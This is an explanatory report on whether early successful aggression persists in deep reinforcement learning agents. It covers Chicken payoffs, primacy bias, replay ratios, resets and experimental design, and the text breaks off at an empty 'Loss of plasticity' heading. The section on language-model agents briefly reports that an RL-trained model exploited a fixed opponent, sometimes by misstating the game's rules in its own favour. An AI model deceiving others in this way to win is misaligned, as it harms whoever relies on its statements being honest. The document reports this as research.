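# Does Early Successful Aggression Become Locked In? Primacy Bias, Shrinking Exploration and Their Remedies in Deep Reinforcement Learning

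## Early wins, aggression and three reasons it may persist

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that brought more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to do this. When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and all of them change at once, so early events can affect what there is to learn later.

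Take two identical agents, A and B, that play the game of Chicken over and over. Biologists know the same game as Hawk-Dove. In each round both agents choose at the same moment between hawk and dove, and the pair of choices fixes their rewards. The first number in each cell goes to A, the second to B:

| | B plays dove | B plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays dove** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A plays hawk** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

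*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses these payoffs for Chicken, with "cooperate" for dove and "defect" for hawk. Suppose that, by chance, A plays hawk and B plays dove in the first few rounds, so A collects 4 each time and B collects 1. A million rounds later, A still plays hawk and B still plays dove. Did those first rounds cause this, and what would make A stop?

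Biologists have studied a similar question in animals, though their findings don't show that software works the same way. Winning one fight often raises an animal's chance of winning the next, which is called the winner effect. Yan, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Winner and loser effects*, pooled 168 effect sizes from animals as different as insects and mammals, and found that earlier winners go on to win about two-thirds of their later fights. But *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* reports almost no trace of the effect, and Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis*, found little that held across players. Biologists also disagree about the mechanism. Smith and Dukas, in *Adaptive significance of winner and loser effects*, suggest that a winner's assertive behaviour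 may deter its opponents, while Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner-loser effects*, propose that the animal revises its estimate of itself.

Some experimenters let the animals sort themselves into winners and losers, and others assign the first win at random. A self-sorted winner may simply be the better fighter that would have won the second fight anyway. Similarly, if an agent was aggressive early and still is, its early wins may not be the cause.

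### From reward to behaviour

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) divides the ways of learning a good policy into two main families. Value-based methods estimate how much reward each action leads to and derive the policy from those estimates. Policy search methods adjust the policy directly.

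The estimate in a value-based method is the action value: the total future reward that follows from taking an action in a given situation. Later rewards usually count for less. With the discount of 0.99 per step that Leibo and colleagues use, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size. A single round of Chicken has no later steps, so the arithmetic is short. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, give the update as

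new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one result moves the estimate. Let both agents start with a value of 0 for each action, and let α be 0.5. After three rounds of A's hawk against B's dove, A's value for hawk has climbed to 2, then 3, then 3.5. B's value for dove has climbed to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. A's value for dove and B's value for hawk are still 0, because neither agent has tried them. If each agent now always takes the action it rates higher, A plays hawk and B plays dove for good, on the strength of three rounds.

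Designers therefore build in some exploration, and the exploration rate measures how far an agent departs from its top-rated action. One common scheme takes a random action with probability epsilon, which Leibo and colleagues lowered steadily from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. Another scheme, softmax, gives every action some probability but favours those with higher values, and a number called the temperature controls how strongly. At a temperature of 1 and with the values just computed, A would play hawk 97% of the time and B would play it 29% of the time. Near zero temperature, each would almost always play its higher-valued action. When exploration falls during training, the agent does most of its sampling early, against an opponent that still behaves more or less at random and will behave quite differently later.

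Two values per agent fit in a small table. In larger environments, a network has to compute the values from input such as an image of the surroundings, and one update shifts the values of many situations at once. The deep Q-networks of Leibo and colleagues work this way. They also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the agent draws random samples to train on again. By default, the buffer holds 100,000 steps and discards the oldest first. *Learning to Play* (2026) classes Q-learning as off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the best policy whatever policy the agent was following at the time, so old experience stays usable. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per new step in the environment. When the ratio is high, an agent trains on its first few experiences many times before it has collected much else.

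Policy-gradient methods belong to the policy-search family. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than average, and the standard versions train only on fresh experience. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) used one of these methods, PPO, with agents that played 512 episodes, updated on the results, and then played 512 more. Such an agent can't replay its first wins from a buffer, although they still influence its weights. It explores through randomness in the policy itself. Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions, and an entropy of zero means that the agent always takes the same action in a given state. The two families overlap. Soft actor-critic, for example, trains an explicit policy and also keeps a replay buffer.

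### When aggression counts as locked in

Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness as how often it takes the action that lowers its opponent's reward, whether or not it intends harm or feels anger. In Chicken, that action is hawk. Switching from dove to hawk cuts the opponent's reward from 3 to 1 if the opponent plays dove, and from 4 to 0 if it plays hawk. In Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues built, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. A hit gives no reward itself, so the agent benefits only by collecting apples that the rival would have eaten.

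Chicken is well suited to studying the lasting effects of luck because the better action depends on what the opponent does. If the opponent plays hawk with probability p, hawk earns 4(1 − p) on average and dove earns 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p. Hawk earns more when p is below one half, and dove when p is above it. The game therefore has two stable Nash equilibria, A as hawk with B as dove and the reverse, in which either agent would earn less by changing its action alone. A third equilibrium, in which both agents play hawk half the time, is unstable. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) places it on the line where the two agents are equally aggressive. That line separates the starting points that lead to one stable outcome from those that lead to the other, so a small lead in aggressiveness grows.

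Lock-in means that early outcomes determine later behaviour, so a different start in the same environment would have ended differently. Persistence means only that the agent was aggressive early and still is. Aggression can persist without being locked in. For example, swapping the two lowest payoffs, so that dove earns 0 against hawk and two hawks earn 1 each, turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hawk then earns more than dove against either opponent (4 rather than 3 against dove, and 1 rather than 0 against hawk). Ordinary learners therefore drift to hawk from almost any start and stay there, so early wins aren't needed to explain their aggression.

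Gathering seems to be a case of this kind. Over 40 million training steps, Leibo and colleagues saw differences in beam use appear early and mostly last. Where learning changed the rate of beam use, it almost always raised it. This resembles lock-in, but the differences were between environments, with agents using the beam more where apples were scarce and where a hit removed the rival for longer. When the researchers matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones, the payoffs had the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

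Evidence for lock-in must come from runs that share an environment but end differently. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) provides the clearest case. Two simple gradient learners in Chicken ended with one always playing hawk and the other always playing dove, and small differences in their initial parameters determined which one played hawk. Both learners followed the exact gradient of their expected payoff, so luck in individual rounds could not have affected the result.

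Rachum and colleagues got a similar result with sampled experience and larger groups. They trained 300 populations of six agents each, pairing agents at random for rounds of Chicken in which each agent observed only its opponent's identity. Every population settled into a stable pecking order, and the 300 populations produced 248 different orders. Six agents can form 720 rankings without cycles, and 300 random draws from these would give about 245 different rankings, so 248 is roughly what chance would produce. The comparison is approximate because a few of the actual orders contained cycles. Nothing about the agents seems to have fixed their ranks in advance. The agents were trained with PPO, which keeps no replay buffer, so arbitrary dominance can emerge without a store of old wins.

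The closest published match to the opening example is *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025). Two deep Q-learners had to cross a 64-by-64 grid to the opposite edge, with a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for every frame spent crossing. Although the task was symmetric, one agent learned to go straight and the other learned to step aside or wait. The straight-going agent was reportedly whichever one had found the reward first. This closely matches the lock-in account, but the number of training runs isn't given. The winners were also self-selected, in the terms of the animal studies, because Reddi and Vinnicombe didn't give the first success to a chosen agent to see whether the roles followed.

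### Three candidate causes

Even where early luck did make an agent aggressive, something must keep it aggressive afterwards. Three causes are plausible, and they produce similar behavior but call for different remedies. The two remedies considered here are a reset, which gives some or all of a network's weights new random values during training, and forced exploration, which raises the exploration rate or varies the agent's conditions after its policy has settled.

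**An overfitted network.** A's network may have fitted its first wins so closely that it no longer learns properly from later experience. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) named this effect and demonstrated it in agents that learn alone. A fresh network could learn well from the same data that the overfitted one had failed to use. In Chicken, A's buffer may already hold evidence in favour of dove that its network isn't learning from. A reset that keeps the buffer should then reduce aggression, probably fast. Forced exploration should do little by itself, since it adds more dove rounds to data that the network already fails to learn from. Both predictions assume that dove pays better against A's present opponents. If it doesn't, a healthy network will learn hawk too.

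**Vanished exploration.** The network may still be able to learn but no longer try the actions it needs to learn about. If an opponent that always plays hawk replaces B in the worked example, A earns 0 per round where dove would earn 1. A's value for hawk halves with each loss, from 3.5 to 1.75, 0.875, 0.44 and so on, but never reaches 0. Its value for dove stays at 0 because A never plays dove, so without exploration A keeps losing indefinitely. One forced try of dove would raise that value to 0.5, which is higher than hawk's value from the third loss onwards, and A would switch. If vanished exploration is the cause, then, forced exploration should work, and the change should last after the forcing stops.

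The effect of a reset is harder to predict here. If the buffer holds only hawk rounds, a reset value network has no data about dove to learn from. But a policy-gradient agent with reset weights acts almost at random for a while, so the reset also increases exploration. A drop in aggression after a reset is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless the experiment holds the exploration rate constant.

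**Yielding opponents.** A may keep playing hawk without any fault in its learning, because hawk is its best reply, the policy that earns most against its opponents' current behaviour. B has learned to play dove, and against dove, hawk earns 4 while dove earns 3. The pecking orders of Rachum and colleagues suggest this explanation, since a middle-ranked agent there plays hawk towards those below it and dove towards those above, which a network stuck on one action would be unlikely to do. If this is the cause, resetting A should fail, because A will relearn hawk for as long as B keeps yielding. But B may stop yielding. While the reset A plays each action half the time, B earns an average of 2 from either action, so a few lucky rounds could swap the roles, still leaving one hawk and one dove.

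Forced exploration should lower A's aggression only while it lasts. If A acts at random with probability epsilon and otherwise plays hawk, it still plays hawk more than half the time for any epsilon below 1, so dove remains B's best reply under the payoffs above. Softmax exploration can do more. Kianercy and Galstyan derive a critical exploration rate above which the two outcomes merge into one, so the starting point no longer affects the result.

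One cause can also replace another within a single run. Suppose overfitting keeps A playing hawk while B still plays hawk fairly often, so that dove would serve A better. B's best reply to A is dove, and B eventually learns to play it. Hawk is then A's best reply, so repairing A's network would not change its behavior. A test late in training can identify what sustains the aggression at that point, but something else may have started it.

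## Measuring aggression from the first episodes onward

Testing two agents after training can show that A plays hawk and B plays dove, but not how those roles developed. A may have played hawk ever since its first wins, or B may have been the hawk for the first half of training. To tell these histories apart, a researcher needs a log that begins with the first episode (one complete play of the environment from its starting state).

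Researchers can't tell from the log of a single run how much of the result was due to luck, so they repeat the run with different random seeds. A random seed is the number from which a program generates its chance events, including the networks' initial weights and the agents' random moves. A new seed changes these events while keeping the same kind of agents and the same environment.

### What to count

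In Chicken, the natural measure of aggression is the aggressiveness share, the fraction of an agent's rounds in which it played hawk. Rachum and colleagues define it over any chosen set of time steps, so a log can hold one value for each block of, say, 1,000 rounds. A single value for all of training would mix early and late behaviour, which the log should keep separate.

In Gathering, the action closest to hawk is firing the beam. Leibo and colleagues calculate the beam-use rate by counting beam actions over a stretch of time and dividing by the time during which both agents were in play. Suppose A fires 60 times in an episode of 1,000 steps, always while B is present, and its hits keep B out of play for 400 of those steps. A's beam-use rate is 60/600, or 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 steps would give 6%, and that figure would tend to fall further as A got better at removing B.

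The beam-use rate counts attempts, including misses and random shots. An agent in Gathering has eight actions, so one that acts entirely at random fires on 12.5% of its steps. At the end of training, the agents still acted at random 10% of the time, which alone produced a rate of 1.25%. A drop in beam use early in training may therefore reflect only the decline in random exploration. The simplest safeguard is to pause training at regular intervals and run a few test episodes with random exploration switched off.

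For larger groups, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a measure called peace, which is the average number of agents in play at any moment. The game has 12 agents, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a hit removes an agent for 25 of them, so 40 hits in an episode lower peace from 12 to about 11. Misses don't affect peace, so it can rise because agents have become better at dodging, and it doesn't show which agents fired.

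Any average over agents has that last problem. Here are three pairs of agents playing Chicken, each with the same average:

| | A's hawk share | B's hawk share | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always hawk, B always dove | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Both choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Roles swap halfway through | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The average stays flat at 0.5 for all three, so plotting it alone could hide the fact that an agent had become aggressive. The gap in the last column separates the settled hawk and dove from the rest. Rachum and colleagues call this gap rapport and define it as the absolute difference between two agents' aggressiveness shares in the rounds where those two met. The name is misleading, since high rapport means that one agent dominates the other. In their experiments, they counted a gap above 0.55 as dominance.

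Rapport, the absolute gap between the two agents' shares, has to be computed block by block, because the pair that swaps roles has a gap of 0 over the whole log but 1 within each half. The absolute gap is 1 both before and after the swap, so the sign (A's share minus B's) is needed to show which agent is the hawk.

A log should also record the agents' choices as pairs, rather than each agent's choices alone, because two pairs of agents can have the same share of hawk choices and the same rapport but earn different payoffs. Under the payoffs used earlier, two agents that each play hawk half the time average 2 per round if they choose independently, but 2.5 if they take turns, with one playing hawk while the other plays dove.

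### Early differences that last

The Gathering experiment is the best-known record of aggression over a long training run. Leibo and colleagues varied how long a collected apple took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after two hits from the beam. The differences in beam use between these environments appeared early and mostly lasted through the 40 million steps (40,000 episodes) of training.

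The design gives little support for reading this as early aggression locking itself in. One reason is that the agents didn't keep training on their first experiences. Their default replay buffer held 100,000 steps, which cover only 100 episodes, or a quarter of one percent of the run, so by episode 200 nothing from the first hundred was left. Early wins could still have had a lasting effect on the network's weights.

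Where apples were scarce, they stayed scarce for all 40,000 episodes. If removing a rival was worthwhile in episode 500, it was probably still worthwhile in episode 39,000, so an agent unaffected by its early history would have had the same reason to fire.

The published rates are also averages for each environment, so they can't show whether one agent of a pair did most of the firing. Leibo and colleagues don't state how many runs went into each average. The experiment gives good evidence that scarcity makes these agents more aggressive, but almost none about whether a different early winner would have led to a different late aggressor.

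It does show how much the agents' settings affect aggression, so anyone comparing logs has to take them into account. Agents that gave more weight to distant rewards fired more, presumably because the benefit of a hit comes only later, from apples that the rival can't collect. Agents with larger networks also fired more, and Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples. Agents with a replay buffer of a million steps were less aggressive than those with 100,000, and the suggested reason is that dodging benefits more from extra experience than aiming does. Two runs that differ in any of these settings can therefore end with different levels of aggression even if early luck played no part.

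### An early habit that reversed

The 12 agents in a study by Perolat and colleagues started out peaceful but did not stay that way, though they should have if agents tended to keep whatever they learned first. They too were deep Q-learners that collected apples and could remove one another with a beam, here with a single hit. But in this game, apples grew back only near other apples. An empty spot regrew its apple with a probability of 10% per step if there were more than four apples within a radius of two squares, and 1% if there were one or two. If there were none, the spot stayed empty for the rest of the episode, so a group that harvested too fast could strip the whole map for that long.

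Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, and the agents got better at finding them and gave up tagging because it gained them nothing. Peace rose steadily, though some of that rise may have come from agents firing fewer random shots as exploration fell. Then the agents became too good at harvesting. At the worst point, they stripped the map by about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

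From about episode 1,500, the trend reversed. The agents learned that when apples were scarce, removing a rival left more for them. They first tagged rivals when apples were very scarce, then when apples were increasingly abundant. Peace declined, but the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because some agents were always out of play, which gave the apples time to grow back.

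These agents learned to tag after hundreds of episodes of learning not to. An early habit doesn't necessarily persist in a deep Q-learner, at least when its circumstances change enough. The exploration rate in these experiments never fell below 10%, and random actions were spread over eight options, so each agent still fired about a dozen random shots per 1,000 steps in play. Those shots may be how the agents learned that the beam had become useful.

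These agents went from peace to aggression, but the question here is about the opposite change. An agent that has learned to win by tagging might be slower to give it up, or might never give it up, and this experiment doesn't test that. It does show that late aggression can't be attributed to early aggression without checking the log. Someone who examined these agents only at episode 4,000 would find frequent tagging and might well attribute it to their first wins, even though they had passed through a long peaceful phase.

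The harvest figures also show why reward is a poor substitute for measuring aggression directly. Tagging changed a great deal between the first and third phases, but the total number of apples harvested barely changed.

A second experiment by Perolat and colleagues bears more directly on lock-in. They put 12 agents, all able to tag, on each of four maps. On each map, they picked the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its rewards through the rest of training. If the early lead was luck, it should soon have disappeared.

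| Map | What became of the early leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Walled regions with one entrance each | Lasted for a time, then faded |
| The same, but with one region richer in apples | Persisted |
| Walled regions with extra entrances | No lasting inequality |
| No walls | No lasting inequality |

On the map with the rich region, the other agents never caught up with the leader, which Perolat and colleagues describe as the lucky agent that first learned to keep others out of its territory. Lock-in would produce this pattern. The result also suggests that lock-in depends on the environment, since an early lead lasted only where there was something valuable that an agent could easily hold.

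Still, the curves show the leader's rewards, not its use of the beam. The analysis also picks the early winner after the fact. An agent that was better at shooting or navigating from the start would have led both early and late on this map, regardless of which agent got lucky first. And if the leader stayed ahead because it held the rich region, the cause was the situation it had created, which other agents could not easily undo, rather than a network unable to learn anything new.

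### A first success that seems to decide the roles

In Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid-crossing experiment, the agent that found the reward first became the aggressive one, going straight while the other yielded. Each agent found a rough path to its target early on, and the roles emerged as the two refined their paths. This happened both when the agents started face to face, where the yielding agent stepped out of the way, and when their paths crossed at right angles, where it waited for the other to pass.

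Reddi and Vinnicombe give neither the number of runs nor any training curves, so this result could be anything from a coincidence to a well-established regularity. If the first reward had no influence on the roles, the first finder would still become the straight-goer half the time by chance. With one pair of agents for each layout, this would happen in both layouts with a probability of one in four. The probability of a perfect record would fall to 1 in 32 with five pairs in total, and to 1 in 1,024 with ten.

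Even a perfect record would not show whether early success caused an agent's later role. A network whose random initial weights happen to make it move in straight lines will tend to reach the far edge sooner. It would also start out closer to becoming the agent that goes straight. In that case the initial weights would explain both the early success and the later role, and taking away the first reward might change nothing. Giving the first success to a chosen agent could have settled this, but Reddi and Vinnicombe didn't try it.

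It is also unclear whether going straight counts as aggression. The analysis assigns the highest reward to going straight unhindered, a lower one to avoiding, and by far the lowest to a collision. An agent that avoids gets the middle reward whatever the other agent does, so going straight harms only an opponent that also goes straight. In Chicken, by contrast, a dove loses 2 points when its opponent switches to hawk. An agent that goes straight plays the hawk's role, but its behaviour is a milder form of aggression than hitting a rival with a beam.

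A log could make the result much stronger with little extra work. It would record each agent's share of straight crossings and number of collisions in each block of episodes, along with the episode in which the agent first reached its target. If both agents were equally likely to go straight until the first reward and diverged only afterwards, the initial weights would be a less convincing explanation for the difference between them.

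### Studies with language-model agents

Since 2025, several groups have studied conflict between agents built on large language models. Few track aggression over training, and none links it to early wins.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study. It used reinforcement learning to train models from several families on three two-player games in which each player can gain at the other's expense. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect". Ordinary training led to greedy play in every game and with every model family. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started out cooperative enough to earn more than greedy players would, but their earnings then drifted down. Because every model became greedy, the incentives of the games explain the result better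 than the luck of individual runs.

Their training curves show average reward, so the problem with averages recurs. In their version of the game, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. An average of 2.5 can mean that one player exploits the other in every round, or that both cooperate in three-quarters of the rounds and both defect in the rest. This ambiguity matters less here than it would with two separate learners, because a model mostly trains against itself.

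Piche and colleagues then trained one of the models on eight seeds with Advantage Alignment, which changes the learning rule so that an agent also takes account of how its actions affect the other player's gains. In most seeds the agents learned to cooperate and to punish defectors, but in two of the three games, two seeds ended up at the reward level of constant defection. Seeds trained in the same environment therefore ended differently, which at first sight suggests lock-in.

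The failing runs failed because the probabilities the model assigned to its own outputs during generation drifted away from those used in training. This made the updates unreliable, and the model increasingly failed to follow the required output format. Two seeds may therefore end differently because training broke down in one of them. Before comparing seeds, it is worth checking that every run was still learning properly at the end.

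In another experiment, the same group trained a model against a fixed opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, and plotted the two players' rewards separately. The model did badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to exploit its opponent, sometimes by misstating the rules in its own favour, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. This exploitation followed a run of early failures, so it doesn't require a past record of winning.

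In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a language model wrote a program to control the agents in Gathering, received feedback on how well the program did, and revised it three times. Some of the revised programs contained elaborate combat routines, while others divided the map into territories and never fired. But all ten agents ran the same program, so any difference between their roles was written into the code from the start rather than gained during play.

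Other recent simulations record aggression without training the agents between measurements. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tracked attacks and sharing over 1,000 steps of a simulated world, and only two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacked at all. *TerraLingua* (2026) found more aggression where food was abundant than under its other resource settings, the reverse of the pattern in Gathering. These are differences between models or between environments. If the weights never change, a curve of aggression over simulated time can't show what training has locked in, even if it looks like a training curve.

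Evolutionary simulations also call for caution, because the average attack rate of a changing population can't show whether any one agent is stuck. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulates populations of more than 60,000 agents that compete for resources, with no rewards and no learning during an agent's life. Each newborn agent receives a slightly altered copy of its parent's network. The overall attack rate can therefore rise because aggressive agents leave more offspring, even if no individual changes.

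### Comparing runs

Logs can support a claim of lock-in only if the environment was the same in every run, different agents won early in different runs, and the early winners in each run were the ones that ended as hawks.

The agents must be the same too, because a built-in difference can easily be mistaken for a lucky start. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), two groups of simulated travellers learned which routes to take through a network. When both groups had the same learning rate, no lasting inequality arose. When one group learned faster, it had shorter travel times and kept that advantage throughout training. In a single run, the faster learners would look as if they had secured their position by winning early, but the same group would win in every run, which suggests that luck played little part.

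With two agents playing Chicken and 20 seeds, the possible results sort themselves out as follows:

| Who is the hawk at the end? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both agents, in every run | The environment rewards hawk against any opponent |
| A, in every run | A has a built-in advantage, such as a higher learning rate |
| A in about half the runs, regardless of who won early | The roles are arbitrary, but early wins don't decide them |
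| A in about half the runs, mostly those in which A won early | Early wins may have decided the roles |

To fill in such a table honestly, the researcher has to define the terms before looking at the results. The early winner could be the agent with the higher total reward in the first 1,000 rounds, and the late hawk the agent whose share exceeds the other's by more than 0.55 in the last 10,000. The researcher also has to count runs in which no hawk emerges. If the early winner ends as the hawk in 15 of 20 runs, chance alone would produce at least that many matches about 2% of the time. Five matches in five runs would be slightly weaker evidence, since chance would produce that result about 3% of the time.

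The logs also have to be long enough to show whether agents keep their ranks. In preliminary trials with higher learning rates, Rachum and colleagues saw agents settle firmly into one rank for a while and later move to another. A log that ended before the move would have made the first rank look permanent.

Even a strong correlation between winning early and playing hawk later doesn't show that early wins cause aggression. As with the grid-crossing result, some initial networks may be more likely to do both. Experimenters can address this by assigning the early wins, for example by training in pairs of runs that start from identical weights. In the first run, A plays its first 1,000 rounds against a scripted opponent that always plays dove, while B plays its first 1,000 against one that always plays hawk. Then A and B play each other. The second run swaps the scripted opponents.

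*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tries a small-scale version of this idea, pitting an agent against a Q-learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and varying the Q-learner's initial action values. When the Q-learner always took its highest-valued action, some initial values let the opponent earn a high average reward, while others limited the opponent to at most the payoff of mutual defection. When the Q-learner kept exploring enough, the initial values no longer mattered. The experiment set the Q-learner's initial values directly instead of giving it early wins, and it used a table of values instead of a deep network. None of the experiments in Gathering, the apple commons or the grid crossing assigned starting conditions.

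If A ends as the hawk in the first run of each pair and B in the second, the early wins decided the roles. If the same agent ends as the hawk in both runs, a difference in the initial weights decided them, and the early wins only revealed it.

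## Testing whether the network has overfitted to its early wins

Paired runs with assigned early wins can show that those wins made A the hawk, but not why A still plays hawk a million rounds later. One possible cause is primacy bias in A's own network, which Nikishin and colleagues define as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". A network overfits when it matches a small set of examples so closely, including their accidental details, that it does badly on other examples.

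Suppose A has trained on its early wins so often that its network has overfitted to them. When B later starts to resist, rounds in which hawk earns 0 enter the buffer, but training on them hardly changes the network. A keeps playing hawk, so almost all its new experience comes from hawk rounds, and the data that could correct it stay scarce. Nikishin and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which a poor policy gathers poor data, but they didn't test it on aggression.

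### How often an agent trains on each experience

Suppose an agent keeps everything it has experienced. Each stored step, or transition, records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. After t steps the buffer holds t transitions. For every new step the agent makes R updates, where R is the replay ratio, and for every update it draws a batch of B transitions at random, all equally likely. The expected number of draws for any one transition at step t is therefore RB/t. Transition i enters the buffer at step i and stays there, so by step N its expected total is

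RB × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N) ≈ RB × ln(N/i).

With a batch of 256, a replay ratio of 1 and a million steps, this gives:

| Transition number | Expected draws by step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,770 |
| 10,000 | 1,180 |
| 100,000 | 590 |
| 500,000 | 177 |
| 900,000 | 27 |

The average is 256. The first tenth of the agent's experience receives a third of all draws, and the second half receives only 15%.

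Early transitions gain their whole advantage before the later ones arrive. From step 500,000 onwards, the agent is as likely to draw transition 500,000 as transition 1,000, so the gap between them stays at about 1,590 draws however long training continues. A higher replay ratio multiplies every number in the table by the same factor, though at a ratio of 9 an agent has made about 9,000 updates by the time it has seen 1,000 transitions.

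A buffer of limited size reduces the effect. The Gathering agents kept only their latest 100,000 steps. With the same batch size and replay ratio as above, transition 1,000 would still be drawn about 1,180 times before the agent discarded it, but every transition collected after the buffer filled would be drawn 256 times.

Extra draws need not have a lasting effect, either. In the worked example's table of values, ten losses in a row cut A's value for hawk to about a thousandth of what it was, no matter how often A had won before. The head start can matter late in training only if something about the network makes it slower to revise than a table.

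Large buffers can also preserve aggression in a network that is working properly. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* that after k episodes the newest one makes up only 1/k of a growing buffer, so new episodes have less and less influence on each update. Suppose B plays dove for 500,000 rounds and then switches permanently to hawk, while A occasionally tries dove at a constant rate. Unless A can observe that something has changed, a network that fits the buffer perfectly will value each action at its average payoff over the stored rounds. Under the payoffs used earlier, hawk looks better until B's hawk rounds make up half the buffer, which happens at round 1,000,000. A would keep losing for half a million rounds without any overfitting. With a buffer of 100,000 rounds, A would switch 50,000 rounds after B did.

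Wu and colleagues found that the weight given to old data affects performance, at least when a simulated humanoid learns to run. When they sampled recent transitions more often, performance rose by 17% to 30%, depending on the replay ratio. When they favoured old transitions, the agent did worse than with uniform sampling, and its network showed more signs of being unable to learn.

### Heavy priming and the buffer swap

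Nikishin and colleagues demonstrated primacy bias with two experiments. Both used soft actor-critic on quadruped-run, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running.

In the first experiment, which Nikishin and colleagues call heavy priming, the agent collected 100 transitions and then made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed at one update per step. An identical agent without the priming learned the task, but the primed agent had still not recovered after nearly a million new transitions. They also tried L2 regularization, a standard guard against overfitting that penalizes large weights, at eleven strengths, and none of them helped.

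This treatment is deliberately extreme. With batches of 256, each of the 100 transitions would be sampled about 256,000 times, roughly a hundred times as often as the 100th transition would be in a million steps of ordinary training. The experiment shows that early data can do lasting damage to a network, but not that ordinary training does such damage.

Experiments that raise the replay ratio, the number of updates per step, provide evidence on ordinary training. Across ten control tasks with a maximum score of about 1,000, the agent's typical score was 500 at one update per step, 459 at nine, 301 at 32 and 39 at 256. The difference between the first two scores is too small to distinguish from variation between runs, so on average the harm becomes clear only somewhere above nine updates per step. Individual tasks can be more sensitive, as quadruped-run is.

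In the second experiment, an agent making nine updates per step did badly on quadruped-run. Nikishin and colleagues then restarted the same agent with fresh random weights, but gave it the failed agent's buffer to begin with. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failed agent had evidently collected enough useful experience but had been unable to learn from it.

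A manual check showed the same thing in another task, where an agent had to swing up a pole and got a reward only if it succeeded. Its network had learned nothing, although about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal.

In the buffer swap, the fresh agent kept collecting its own experience, so some of its improvement may have come from new data rather than the inherited buffer. This matters little for showing that an agent can recover, but it matters more for finding out what made an agent aggressive, because a fresh agent plays differently at first and its opponents may respond.

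### Overfitting or runaway values?

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment and disagreed with the earlier explanation of what had gone wrong. They used an easier task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, and primed the agent on 1,000 transitions with 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. Agents primed with more updates generally took longer to start learning, but they could recover. The different task and the larger first sample may explain some of the difference from the earlier result.

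Their main objection is that the action values rose far above what the rewards could justify, even for situations and actions in the training data. A network that had merely overfitted its first transitions should at least have the right values for those transitions.

The proposed mechanism starts with actions the agent has never tried. To update a value, the agent adds the reward it received to its estimate of future reward. That estimate depends on the action its policy would take next, which may not be in the buffer. If the network overrates this action, the error passes into the value of the action before it. The next update builds on the inflated value, and the optimizer's momentum makes it rise faster. After priming, the agent has to unlearn these inflated values before it can make progress.

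Hussing and colleagues then rescaled the features entering the network's last layer to a fixed length. The values then stayed reasonable during priming, and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed. This is strong evidence that runaway values caused most of the damage in this task. In their wider benchmark, though, resetting the networks still helped somewhat after the rescaling, so there were other problems as well. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) still uses the older account, describing primacy bias as overfitting to earlier experience while the dataset grows.

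A simple check of a hawk's value estimates can help show which of these explanations applies to it. In repeated Chicken with a discount of 0.99 per round, no policy can earn more than 4 per round, so no true action value can exceed 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400. An estimate of 5,000 for playing hawk would suggest runaway values, while an estimate of 390 in an agent that now loses most of its rounds would fit the overfitting account better. If the agent treats each round as complete in itself, as in the worked example, its updates include no estimate of the future, so values can't run away in this way.

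### Loss of plasticity

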